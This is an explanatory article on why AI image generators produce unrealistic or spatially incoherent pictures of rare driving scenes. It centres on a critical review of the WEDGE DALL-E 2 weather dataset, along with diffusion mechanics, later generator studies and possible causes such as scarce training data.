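# Unrealistic and spatially incoherent AI-generated images of rare driving scenes

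## How driving images are generated, and what makes a scene out-of-distribution

An image generator is an AI model that produces a picture from a written description, sometimes with other inputs such as a photograph or a layout of the objects. Developers of self-driving cars use image generators to create road scenes that their cameras rarely record, such as a hurricane, dense snow or an animal on a motorway, and then train or test driving software on these images.

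Many of these pictures lack realism or spatial coherence. A realistic picture closely resembles a real photograph of the stated condition, but some of these look like fantasy art or a film poster. In a spatially coherent picture, the objects' position, size, orientation, contact and overlap agree with one another and with a single camera view. Pictures without this coherence may show a deer hovering above the asphalt, or a lorry smaller than the cyclist next to it. Plausibility is a separate property that depends on whether the depicted situation could physically occur, however well the model renders it. A crude drawing of a flooded street is plausible but unrealistic, while a picture of a lorry balanced on a traffic light is implausible even if it looks like a photograph.

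The early evidence of these failures dates from 2023 and concerns DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022. Generators from 2025 and 2026 work partly on different principles, so they do not necessarily share DALL-E 2's faults.

### Why developers want pictures of rare scenes

Driving software learns mostly from recorded driving, and most recorded driving is uneventful. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025; last updated October 2026), a survey, lists the "long tail" first among technical obstacles. The term covers the many kinds of event, including unusual weather and lighting, that are each too rare for a fleet to record in quantity but still matter for safety. Testers face the same shortage. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, describes finding realistic, critical test scenarios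 as a key unsolved problem. Testers previously drew scenarios from expert knowledge, recorded data, or search algorithms that look for dangerous settings in a simulator, and generative models now provide another source.

A rare scene can cause a driving system to fail even when it has a very long record of ordinary driving. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides in every other market.

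It was the second such pause of the year. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that similar incidents in May had led to a six-week recall, in which Waymo updated its software to deal better with emergency road closures and construction. Waymo said that the November encounters with construction zones caused no injuries or collisions. By the company's own count, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Cars can therefore have a good average safety record and still not handle one uncommon kind of scene well. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must now prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026,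 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

None of these accounts attributes the failures to a lack of training images. Nine months earlier, Waymo had also announced a generative simulator for rare events. So the episode explains the demand for rare scenes, but it isn't evidence that synthetic images meet that demand.

### Diffusion, step by step

DALL-E 2 and many later generators use a method called diffusion. As Song and colleagues describe it, developers add noise to training images, and a network learns to remove the noise one step at a time.

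In training, a photograph is a long list of pixel values, *x*₀. The computer mixes it with random noise *ε* of the same size:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

The number *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often across a thousand steps. When *a*ₜ is 0.81, the mixture contains 0.9 of the photograph and about 0.44 of the noise, and a street is still easy to make out. When *a*ₜ is 0.01, the mixture contains 0.1 of the photograph and 0.995 of the noise, and a person sees only static. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a representation of the caption, and it outputs an estimate of *ε*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added. The training set can contain hundreds of millions of captioned images.

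A separate text encoder turns the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. Similar texts or images get embeddings that lie close together, so "heavy snow on a motorway" and "a blizzard on the highway" have neighbouring embeddings although they share few words. DALL-E 2 uses embeddings from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions to place matching pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart.

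The program generates a new picture from pure noise. Given the caption, the network predicts which part of the input is noise. The program removes a portion of that predicted noise and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result. A few dozen rounds are usually enough. The early rounds determine the large shapes, such as the sky, the road and the dark area where a vehicle will be, and the late rounds fill in texture. A different random start gives a different picture for the same caption, and a setting called guidance strength controls how strongly the caption influences the result.

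Many generators run all these rounds on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder network then expands into pixels. DALL-E 2 instead turns the caption's embedding into an image embedding, makes a small picture from that, and enlarges the picture with further diffusion models.

Given the caption "a deer on a motorway in dense fog", this procedure never constructs a road surface, a deer of a certain height or a camera at a certain distance. Whether the hooves meet the asphalt depends on patterns the network learned from its training images.

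Several recent generators are part of multimodal language models, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, and many of these work differently from diffusion models. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a short chunk of text) after another, which is called autoregressive generation. The same network can also predict tokens that stand for patches of an image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. OpenAI described the generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive, in contrast to DALL-E. Because the network that interprets the request also produces the picture, the request need not pass through a single fixed embedding, and the user can supply photographs and corrections in the same conversation. The distinction between autoregressive and diffusion generators is not always clear, since some systems predict tokens first and leave the final rendering to a diffusion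 model, and companies seldom publish the full design.

### Four routes to a driving image

The inputs that steer a generator, called its conditioning, matter at least as much as the choice between diffusion and token prediction, because they determine how much of the scene the model has to fill in.

A model given only a text caption generates every detail the caption leaves out. A developer can describe any scene in a sentence and get hundreds of versions, which made this the obvious approach to try in 2022 and 2023. But the sentence specifies almost nothing about geometry. For example, "a moose on the road ahead" doesn't specify the lane, the distance, the camera height or the curve of the road.

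An image-editing model changes a real photograph according to an instruction, for example by turning a dry street into a snowy one. The picture begins with correct geometry because the street, cars and viewpoint come from the photograph, but the edit can still distort it. The edit should meet the standard of semantic preservation, which means that the objects and road layout must stay as they were except where the new condition would hide or alter them. Snow may cover lane markings, but it must not remove a pedestrian. This method is limited by its need for a suitable starting photograph.

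A developer can also give the model boxes that mark where each vehicle should appear, a depth map that gives the distance to every point, or a rough 3D scene rendered from a chosen camera position. This layout sets the objects' position, size and overlap, as far as the model follows it, and the model adds surfaces and light.

Video world models generate frames that respond to actions, so the scene changes when a simulated car brakes or steers. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, in *The Waymo World Model*. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera images and the output of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. They can control the scenes with driving actions, the layout of the road and other road users, or a text prompt. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating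 furniture and a tropical city under snow.

Waymo's announcement compares its generative model with 3D reconstruction, a technique that rebuilds a recorded drive as a 3D scene. Waymo reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured what lies there, whereas the generative model fills the gap. The model does this by inventing the missing content. For the highest degree of "realism and factuality", Waymo points to simulations that the model derives from actual dashcam footage. The announcement's demonstrations are good evidence of what a 2026 system can depict, but without measurements they are weak evidence of how often the depictions are right.

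Developers also mix these methods. Waymo's system, for example, accepts text, a layout and real footage. In general, the more of the scene a developer takes from a photograph or a layout, the fewer geometric errors the model can make, but the more work it takes to create a scene that nobody has photographed or modelled.

### Two meanings of "vision-language model"

The term "vision-language model" (VLM) causes confusion in this literature because papers use it for two kinds of model. It now most often means a model that takes images and text and answers in text, for example to describe a street photograph or judge whether a picture looks real. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a paper on perception with such models, uses the term this way. Its reference list, however, includes WEDGE, a 2023 dataset of driving images in bad weather, whose subtitle reads "built from generative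 vision-language models". That subtitle refers to DALL-E 2, which generates images from text.

The broader use of "vision language model" (VLM), which includes image generators, was accepted in 2023. *Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorted VLMs by input and output. Multimodal-to-text models take text with images or video and output text, while vision-to-text models need only the images or video. Multimodal-to-vision models take an image and text and output an image or video, so this class includes image generators that accept a photograph. In 2025, Song and colleagues still counted image generation as a VLM task, although the examples they named, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, interpret images rather than generate them.

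"Image generator" is a clearer name for DALL-E 2 than "VLM". VLMs in the current sense are now used to evaluate generated images, so a reader who takes the 2023 title at face value could confuse the model that evaluates images with the one that generates them. A multimodal chatbot that can both interpret and generate images can fill either role.

### Out-of-distribution, relative to a dataset

Researchers call a scene out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is rare or absent in a reference dataset. Whether a scene is OOD therefore depends on the dataset, and synthetic driving images involve at least two: the recordings used to train the driving software and the images used to train the generator.

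An elephant on the road is far outside any ordinary driving dataset, but the internet has plenty of pictures of elephants and of roads. This difference makes general-purpose generators attractive. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own drives is limited to what the fleet has encountered, while Genie 3's training on a very large and varied set of videos lets engineers explore situations the fleet never observed. The argument is weaker when a scene is rare in both datasets. Pictures of elephants and roads may be common, for example, while convincing views of an elephant through a windscreen, at dusk and half hidden by a van, are rare. Wang and colleagues define generative models as models that learn the distribution of their training data and produce new items with highly similar statistics. Generating something that the training data barely contains falls outside that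 definition.

Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) noted in *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models* that the field has no clear definition of an OOD driving scenario. They used the term for rare cases that a car does not usually encounter in urban driving and that developers may therefore have left out of training. Drawing on accident reports, they divided these cases into environmental and interactional scenes. In an environmental scene, some part of the surroundings is very unusual, as with heavy snowfall, dense fog, a fallen tree or large debris. In an interactional scene, another road user or moving actor behaves unexpectedly, as when a pedestrian suddenly crosses in an odd place or a deer runs out.

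A single image can show fog or a fallen tree, but a sudden lane change happens over time, and one frame of it may look like normal traffic. The paper contains limited evidence of this. Aasi and colleagues showed three frames from each simulated scenario to three VLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The models identified what was unusual in 77% to 85% of cases on average, but did markedly worse on sudden lane changes and on vehicles driving the wrong way.

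The researchers had GPT-4o build a tree in which each path describes one rare scene. Another language model proposed more scenes over 100 rounds, and the tree grew from 40 nodes to 77. The results included a construction area with wrongly placed barricades and a sudden police checkpoint, similar to what Waymo's cars met on the freeway two years later.

The researchers then devised a score called OOD-ness to measure how unusual the descriptions were. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding, and the score uses cosine similarity to compare it with a reference set of text descriptions of scenes from nuScenes, a widely used dataset of urban driving. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers then average the scores of all descriptions, and a higher average is supposed to mean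 a more unusual set. A companion score, diversity, is minus the average similarity between each description and its nearest neighbour in its own set.

| Set of descriptions | OOD-ness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes baseline | −0.953 | −0.781 |
| 10 generated | −0.677 | −0.635 |
| 100 generated | −0.691 | −0.638 |
| 1,000 generated | −0.690 | −0.642 |
| 130 that a simulator can show | −0.765 | −0.762 |

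The formula in the paper does not fit these numbers. As printed, the OOD-ness of a description is the smallest cosine similarity between it and any reference description. An average of −0.953 would then mean that almost every ordinary traffic description has a near-opposite somewhere in nuScenes, which is hard to believe of short texts about the same kind of street. The direction is wrong as well, since a higher minimum similarity would make a description less unusual. Everything falls into place if the score is minus the largest similarity:

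OOD-ness = −maxᵢ cos(*b*ᵢ, *o*) = minᵢ [−cos(*b*ᵢ, *o*)]

Here *o* is the embedding of the new description and *b*ᵢ runs over the reference embeddings. The right-hand form suggests that the printed formula is just missing a minus sign. If so, a nuScenes description has, on average, a neighbour elsewhere in nuScenes with similarity 0.953, while the closest match for a generated description reaches only about 0.690. The baseline's diversity should then be close to its OOD-ness, because both depend on the nearest neighbour within nuScenes, but its diversity is −0.781. A smaller sample for the diversity figure could explain this, but the paper does not give the sample size.

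Some of the wide gap between 0.953 and 0.690 may come from writing style. The nuScenes descriptions resemble one another in phrasing as well as in content, and GPT-4o's phrasing is different. The paper does not include GPT-4o descriptions of ordinary scenes, which would have separated the effect of style from that of content.

The last row of the table helps explain why people use image generators. Aasi and colleagues had to cut the tree from 77 nodes to 22 to stage their scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator with a fixed library of vehicles, props and weather settings. The remaining scenarios scored closer to everyday traffic. An image generator isn't limited to a fixed library, but it doesn't guarantee, as a simulator does, that every object has a definite size and place in one 3D world.

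A high score doesn't guarantee a useful scene either. The researchers warn that some generated scenarios are possible in theory but extremely unlikely, and they propose an upper limit on OOD-ness to exclude them. The score also depends only on the sentence, so two pictures made from the same sentence receive the same OOD-ness, even if one could pass for a dashcam photograph and the other shows the deer floating over the crash barrier.

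## What DALL-E 2 got wrong in sixteen weather conditions

A score computed from descriptions cannot detect a floating deer, so someone has to look at the pictures. Marathe, Ramanan and colleagues (2023) did this in *WEDGE* for 3,360 road scenes they had generated with DALL-E 2. The paper and its dataset share the name, which is short for "WEather images by DALL-E GEneration". The researchers wanted training data for bad weather and catalogued the faults as a by-product. Their catalogue covers only DALL-E 2 as it was in early 2023.

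Recording bad weather on real roads is expensive and sometimes dangerous. None of the public driving datasets the researchers compared covered more than four kinds of bad weather.

### One template, 256 prompts

Every prompt had the form "{Objects} on {scenes} when {weather}". The objects were cars, trucks, buses or people crossing, and the scenes were highway, road, traffic jam or expressway. The sixteen weather words covered the four seasons, day and night, sun and cloud, rain, snow, fog, dust, wind, lightning, hurricanes and tornadoes. This gave 16 prompts for each condition and 256 in all. For each condition, the researchers sampled the prompts at random until they had 210 images, about 13 per prompt.

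Half of these "16 extreme weather conditions", as the abstract calls them, are seasons, times of day or ordinary skies. The paper's table of other driving datasets lists none with hurricanes, tornadoes, lightning or wind.

The template also doesn't ask for a photograph or specify a camera position, so a cartoon with an aerial view would satisfy it. Some of the prompts it allows are strange, such as "People crossing on expressway when tornado", and a generator that follows them faithfully will produce odd pictures.

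The researchers checked the images by hand for errors, mismatches and inconsistencies, and sorted them by weather word. They then drew 16,513 boxes around cars, people, buses, trucks and vans, about five per image, and checked those too. They included barely visible objects, such as headlights in fog. The researchers didn't report how many images they rejected, but they listed 210 queries and 210 images for each condition, so they either rejected none or replaced the ones they did. Many faulty images stayed in the dataset.

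### Which conditions looked real

Marathe and colleagues assessed each condition separately. The snow images closely resembled real winter scenes, with falling flakes and poor visibility. The rain images looked like a busy road seen by a sensor behind a windscreen, and the fog was dense enough to hide pedestrians. The lightning scenes looked realistic, but the sky took up too much of the frame. In the night images, distant vehicles often appeared only as blurred lights, which is roughly how a camera records them.

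The hurricane images were unrealistic. So were "a good number" of the tornado images, although others had the right gloom, wind and distant funnels. In the unrealistic ones, the tornado stood directly on top of a car, as in a cartoon or video game. The windy images were either realistic or showed disasters, with wrecked vehicles, uprooting winds and objects that faded away.

For a few conditions, each image may be good on its own, but the 210 images together give a narrow idea of the season. Spring images often showed cherry blossom, and autumn images showed the bright foliage of northern regions. Winter was almost always white, which is wrong for warm countries.

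The researchers also trained ten image classifiers to name the condition, using 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. The best classifier was right on 53.87% of the test images, against 6.25% for random guessing. This result is weak evidence about realism, because even the researchers found spring scenes hard to tell from sunny or daytime ones, and a classifier would confuse them however well DALL-E 2 had rendered them. The same classifier scored 99.33% on its training images, which suggests that it had largely memorised them.

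### Appearance, plausibility and spatial coherence

The paper lists its anomalies in one long run. They are easier to assess when sorted by the property that each one violates.

Many of DALL-E 2's errors were errors of appearance. Some scenes matched the prompt but came out as sketches or animation. Others had erroneous green patches, paint-like smears or leaking lights. DALL-E 2 rendered nearby objects better than distant ones, which often lacked the features a detector needs to tell one class from another. Separate objects sometimes merged into one strange figure. People were the hardest subject, and some had parts missing; the workshop version of the paper mentions "humans without heads". This is primarily a rendering failure, because the prompt asked for people and the model rendered them incompletely, but it could also count as a plausibility error, since a headless pedestrian is impossible.

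The clearest error of plausibility is a group of extraterrestrial creatures crossing the road in dusty scenes, which Marathe and colleagues attributed to a resemblance between dusty terrain and pictures of Mars. The tornado on the car roof is probably also an error of this kind. But the dataset also contains burst tyres, car crashes and tornadoes tearing the roofs off buses, and the researchers called these anomalies beneficial because they looked very realistic and ordinary driving datasets seldom include them.

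The evidence on spatial coherence is the thinnest. The researchers wrote that spatial anomalies "frequently" distorted the placement, positioning, orientation and interaction of objects, and that shadows were inconsistent. They did not say whether vehicles floated, faced the wrong way, overlapped or were the wrong size for their distance. Even the tornado image is ambiguous. If the funnel was meant to be far away and the model drew the funnel's base on the roof of a nearby car, the picture has a depth error, but the weather it shows is possible.

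A developer might have removed the sketches by adding "dashcam photograph" to the template, but that would not have corrected where the shadows fell.

The paper describes how common these faults were only as "often", "frequently" or "a good number", so readers cannot tell whether 5% or 60% of the tornado images were unusable, or whether misplaced objects were more common than malformed ones. The project's web page includes a gallery of "Anomalies and Interesting Examples", but readers cannot estimate a rate from selected images. Marathe and colleagues suggested that the faults arose because realistic training photographs of such extreme conditions are scarce, but they did not test this.

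### Why pixel comparisons missed the faults

The researchers tried to measure how much the generated images differed from real ones. They took the real images from DAWN, a set of 1,000 road photographs taken in fog, snow, rain and sand. They compared samples of DAWN photographs and WEDGE images using six pixel-based measures. As a baseline, they also compared unaltered DAWN photographs with ones they had altered using simple filters, such as blurring or sharpening.

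The two sets of scores overlapped. Marathe and colleagues concluded that the gap between real and generated images was comparable to the gap that a filter causes, and counted this in the dataset's favour, even though the dataset contained the headless people and the misplaced tornadoes.

One of the six measures, root mean squared error, shows how this can happen. It compares two pictures *x* and *y* pixel by pixel:

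RMSE = √[ (1/*N*) · Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² ]

Here *N* is the number of pixels, and each value runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Two unrelated street scenes differ greatly at most pixels because the sky, the road and the cars are in different places. If their RMSE is 70, the mean squared difference is 4,900. Removing a pedestrian's head from one picture might change 900 pixels in an image of 1,024 by 1,024, or 0.09% of the total. Even if the squared difference at each of these pixels rises by 10,000, the mean rises by only 8.6, and the RMSE goes from 70 to 70.06.

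Peak signal-to-noise ratio, another of the six, is a logarithm of the same quantity and changes just as little. The structural similarity index compares local brightness, contrast and texture, so it is more sensitive to structure, but it too matches each location in one picture with the same location in the other. None of the measures accounts for how many heads a person has or where a tornado can occur.

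The baseline also has a problem, because the filtered photograph seems, from the paper's description, to be compared with a photograph of a different scene. If so, both sets of scores mostly reflect the difference between two unrelated street scenes, and they would overlap for almost any collection of road pictures. The researchers also did not score the anomalous images separately, which would have directly tested whether the measures respond to anomalies.

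### Detection in real bad weather

In a more practical test, the researchers checked whether the images help a detector, a program that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. They used three versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN, the largest built on a network called ResNet-50 and the other two on the smaller MobileNet. All three had already been trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs that the researchers treat as good-weather data. The researchers fine-tuned the detectors on WEDGE, meaning that they continued the training on the new images, and then tested them on DAWN, without using any DAWN images in training.

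The results are in average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 for each class of object. A detection is correct if its box overlaps a hand-drawn box of the same class closely enough. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, recall is the share of objects the detector finds, and AP averages precision over the range of recall. The mean AP over all classes is mAP. The table shows the scores on the complete DAWN set before and after fine-tuning.

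| Class | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | MobileNet, low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 30.54 → 35.02 | 23.66 → 30.67 | 12.91 → 22.08 |
| Car | 69.13 → 68.09 | 60.64 → 59.81 | 37.56 → 39.52 |
| Person | 70.31 → 54.29 | 55.96 → 34.61 | 34.93 → 23.97 |
| Bus | 38.64 → 27.48 | 32.78 → 14.06 | 20.90 → 7.81 |
| Motorcycle | 52.17 → 0 | 38.55 → 0 | 23.15 → 0 |
| Bicycle | 30.56 → 0 | 28.75 → 0 | 18.95 → 0 |
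| mAP | 48.55 → 30.81 | 40.05 → 23.19 | 24.73 → 15.56 |

The researchers led their abstract with the truck result, a gain of 4.48 points for the ResNet-50 version. Truck scores rose in all three versions, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke of one network. But scores for people and buses fell in all three, as did the overall mean.

Most of the fall in mAP came from motorcycles and bicycles, which were neither in the prompts nor among the five classes that the researchers annotated. A detector trained on other classes can lose its ability to detect these two, even if every training image is a flawless photograph. For the ResNet-50 version, the loss of the two classes accounts for 13.8 of the 17.7 points. The part that image quality might explain is the smaller drop in the mean over the four remaining classes, from 52.15 to 46.22. Marathe and colleagues suggested trying detectors that can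 learn new material without forgetting the old.

To explain the split between trucks and people, the researchers proposed that DALL-E 2 generated trucks well and people badly, so the detector learned a wrong idea of what a person looks like. They added that the generator may have obscured people by design, to protect privacy. The explanation is reasonable, but some of the paper's numbers don't fit it well.

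Fine-tuning lowered the ResNet-50 version's score for people from 82.69 to 58.97 in snow and from 69.98 to 45.11 in fog, although the researchers had found the snow and fog images convincing. In rain, the score for people rose slightly, from 70.10 to 71.46, and the scores for cars, buses and trucks rose too. If badly drawn people were the only problem, the score for people should have fallen in rain as well. Some classes are scarce in some kinds of weather, and the researchers warn that estimates for them are less reliable, so the rain result is weak evidence.

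The original detector's scores before fine-tuning do not support the idea that drawing quality alone decided which classes gained from fine-tuning. If DALL-E 2 had drawn one class much better than the others, a detector trained on photographs should recognise that class more easily in the generated images. On WEDGE, the detector reached 78% of its DAWN score for buses, 61% for trucks, 48% for people and 45% for cars. Yet fine-tuning lowered the score for buses, the most recognisable class by this comparison, by 11 points, and barely changed the score for cars, the least recognisable. The comparison is crude, partly because the WEDGE boxes include vehicles that are visible only as a pair of lights, which lowers the scores for vehicles.

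The researchers say that limits in how they labelled the images may have contributed. They also show a case where the fine-tuned detector finds trucks better but raises false alarms, which they connect to the lower score for cars. They did not isolate the effect of bad images, which would have required training one detector on the whole dataset and another on a version without the malformed people. They state that their findings apply only to this case study.

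### How a 2025 survey restated the finding

Two years later, Song and colleagues' review of 91 studies listed the WEDGE anomalies among the "hallucination issues" of vision-language models, next to language-related failures such as syntax errors in simulator code and misread accident sketches. The review lists the limitations of diffusion models separately and leaves WEDGE out of that list, although DALL-E 2 generates its images by diffusion. Because the label has two meanings, the headless people seem to come from models that interpret images.

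The survey words some of these findings more strongly than the original paper. Marathe and colleagues wrote that hurricanes looked unrealistic, while the survey says they are "depicted in implausible ways", which is a claim about what could happen rather than about appearance. The original paper said the shift towards fantasy in rarer conditions "may be due to" a lack of realistic training images, which the survey changes to "likely due to". The survey adds that the spatial anomalies compromise the scenes' "spatial coherence", which is a fair summary, and treats the whole set as evidence of challenges that VLMs face in general. It reports no new test of these anomalies, so its 2025 statement rests on the same 3,360 images from 2023.

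### Newer generators

No one seems to have published a study that reruns the WEDGE prompts on a later generator. The closest studies differ from WEDGE in the conditions they cover, their prompts or how they judge the images.

Two of them cover weather that DALL-E 2 already handled fairly well. *Time To Shine* (2024) used Midjourney to generate images of snow, fog and rain, and reported better detection in harsh weather after training on them. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) compared six generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3, on one prompt for a rainy road and one for a foggy road. The evaluators judged that all six generally did well, though they found the rain images from DALL-E 3 and the Chinese generator Jimeng less realistic than the others. Jimeng also put pedestrians in the middle of the foggy road, which the evaluators marked as a breach of common sense. People do sometimes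 walk in the road, though, and a developer looking for rare scenes might want that picture. Because the comparison used only two prompts and included no hurricane or tornado, it cannot show whether the worst WEDGE failures persist.

The closest thing to a count comes from a study of road construction images. For *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 to generate two images from each of 75 official US reports of severe injuries in highway, street and bridge construction. Three professionals and three civil engineering students answered yes-or-no questions about the 150 images. The figures below are shares of all ratings.

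| Question | Passed |
|---|---|
| No watermarks, stray text or similar artefacts | 94.9% |
| Physically plausible rendering | 87.7% |
| Logical arrangement for a real work zone | 79.3% |
| Accident matches the report | 62.3% |

The images averaged 4.14 on a scale from 1 ("Looks like an AI-generated photo") to 5 ("Looks like a real photo"). They looked much more like photographs than fantasy art, but some were still implausible or spatially incoherent. One image shows a worker and a machine wheel that are both far too large, and another shows a welding tool plugged into the head of an excavator. The most common failure was showing the wrong accident, which a viewer can't notice without reading the report.

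These percentages cannot be compared with DALL-E 2's, because nobody counted DALL-E 2's errors. The prompts were also far more detailed. A language model first turned each report into a description of the road, the work under way and the accident, and a fixed instruction then asked for a photorealistic view at eye level. Some of the improvement over 2023 may come from these prompts rather than from the generator. The reviewers often disagreed about the two middle questions in the table, and two of the six supplied about 84% of the evaluations. Neece and colleagues do show that a leading generator of early 2026, even with a careful prompt, produced road scenes that reviewers rejected as badly arranged in about one rating out of five.

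## Why rare conditions come out as fantasy or cliché

Marathe and colleagues suggested that DALL-E 2's hurricanes and tornadoes looked unreal because realistic training photographs of them are scarce. Another possible explanation is that many of the images captioned "tornado" or "hurricane" on web pages are posters, film stills and cartoons, which the generator reproduced faithfully. A high guidance strength could also be the cause, because it favours the most recognisable version of whatever the caption names. These causes can act together, but they have different remedies. A developer would collect more photographs for the first, sort the training images by type for the second, and turn the guidance down for the third.

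### Too few matching photographs

Generators tend to do worse on subjects that their training data rarely contains. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five large collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Twenty-four of these were image generators, many of them versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available diffusion models. Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

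score ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training images that show the concept, and *a* and *b* are constants. Going from 100 images to 1,000 therefore gives the same gain as going from 100,000 to a million. More than two thirds of the concepts made up an almost negligible share of the data. When the researchers tried three generators on some of the rarest concepts, the pictures often showed the wrong thing.

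This is a correlation across models that all predate 2024. The main score for the generators measured how attractive a picture looks, although human ratings and prompt-matching scores followed similar trends. The count is also limited to single concepts. "Tornado" and "road" are probably not rare words in web captions, but photographs of ordinary traffic with a tornado at a believable distance behind it are rare, so the frequency of combinations matters more here.

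*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured such combinations with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log[ *p*(both) / (*p*(first) · *p*(second)) ]

Suppose that 1% of captions mention a road and 0.1% mention a hurricane. By chance alone, both words would appear in 0.001% of captions. If only 0.0001% contain both, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.1, and the PMI, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is negative. For CLIP models trained on 400 million web images, PMI correlated almost perfectly with accuracy in recognising pairs of objects (*r* = 0.97), and accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the pairs with the highest and lowest PMI. CLIP only recognises images, but DALL-E 2 depends on CLIP embeddings to generate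 them, so a weakness in CLIP could carry over.

Researchers have to control the training data to show that scarcity causes the failures. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small diffusion models on 54,000 pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They made one feature, such as red in the back position, steadily rarer. The models' success at drawing a combination with that feature fell slowly until the feature appeared in about 1% of the pictures, or roughly 540, and then dropped sharply. This threshold may depend on the absolute number or on the share, so it is of little use for estimating how many hurricane photographs a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images would need.

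Variety in the training data seems to matter more than volume. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on some pairings of shape and colour and tested them on the others, keeping the total at about 15,000 pictures. When each shape had appeared in only two colours on average, the models drew about 40% of the new pairings correctly. With four colours they drew between 59% and 100% correctly, depending on the set-up, and with six or more they drew 100% correctly. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve the results.

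If this holds for photographs, another thousand pictures of hurricanes over palm-lined beaches would help a generator less than a smaller set that also shows them over motorways, car parks and city streets. Sethi and colleagues leave that open, since they used tiny pictures of plain shapes. They also found that models combine familiar things much more easily than they exceed the familiar range. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels succeeded up to 24 pixels and failed from 27, and raising the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 did not extend that limit. Generators might fail in a similar way on fog denser than any in their training data.

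### Posters, film stills and cartoons

The failed pictures tend to look like cartoons and video games, which suggests that the training data showed tornadoes and hurricanes largely in those forms. Scarcity alone does not explain the fantasy look, because a generator short of hurricane photographs could just as well produce a blurred storm or ordinary rain.

Several patterns in DALL-E 2's images fit this idea, besides the Martian look of its dusty scenes. Sky filled its lightning scenes, and photographers point their cameras at the sky in a thunderstorm. People photograph cherry blossom more often than an ordinary road in April. The conditions DALL-E 2 rendered convincingly were snow, rain and fog, which drivers often meet and photograph. This evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI has not published DALL-E 2's training images.

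The skew toward film stills and drawings is a plausible guess without a direct count of each type of image. The frequency counts above do not provide one, because Udandarao and colleagues recorded whether a concept appeared in both the caption and the picture, so a film still of a tornado counted the same as a photograph. Open datasets would allow a direct count. A researcher could select every image whose caption mentions a tornado, classify each as a photograph, film still, poster or drawing, and do the same for "fog" and "snow". If drawings and film stills were much more common for tornadoes than for fog, that would support the explanation.

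Captions can also leave out or mismatch what an image shows. In the five collections, between 5% and 36% of image and caption pairs had no detected concept in common. A caption may also name the storm without mentioning that the picture is a film poster. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested the effect of missing details by deleting them from their training captions. Their models then drew the unmentioned feature correctly about as often as chance would predict, even when the prompt described it in full. By analogy, adding "photograph" to a prompt may help little if the training captions seldom distinguished photographs from posters.

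### How guidance exaggerates

Even a balanced training set can give lopsided results because of the way generators use the caption. A diffusion model can predict the noise in a picture with the caption or without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to do both by deleting the caption from a random share of the training examples. At each step of generation, the program combines the two predictions:

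*e* = *e*(no text) + *w*[*e*(text) − *e*(no text)]

Here *e* is the program's noise prediction, and *w* is the guidance strength. At *w* = 0 the caption has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the program uses the captioned prediction unchanged. Above 1, it moves the prediction further in the direction the caption shifted it. If the network predicts 0.20 for one pixel without the caption and 0.30 with it, *w* = 3 gives 0.50. Ho and Salimans give plain captioned generation the value 0, so their *w* is one lower than the *w* used here. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) sets out both conventions.

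Bayes' rule gives an approximate idea of what this does to the results. It states that

log *p*(image | text) = log *p*(image) + log *p*(text | image) − log *p*(text)

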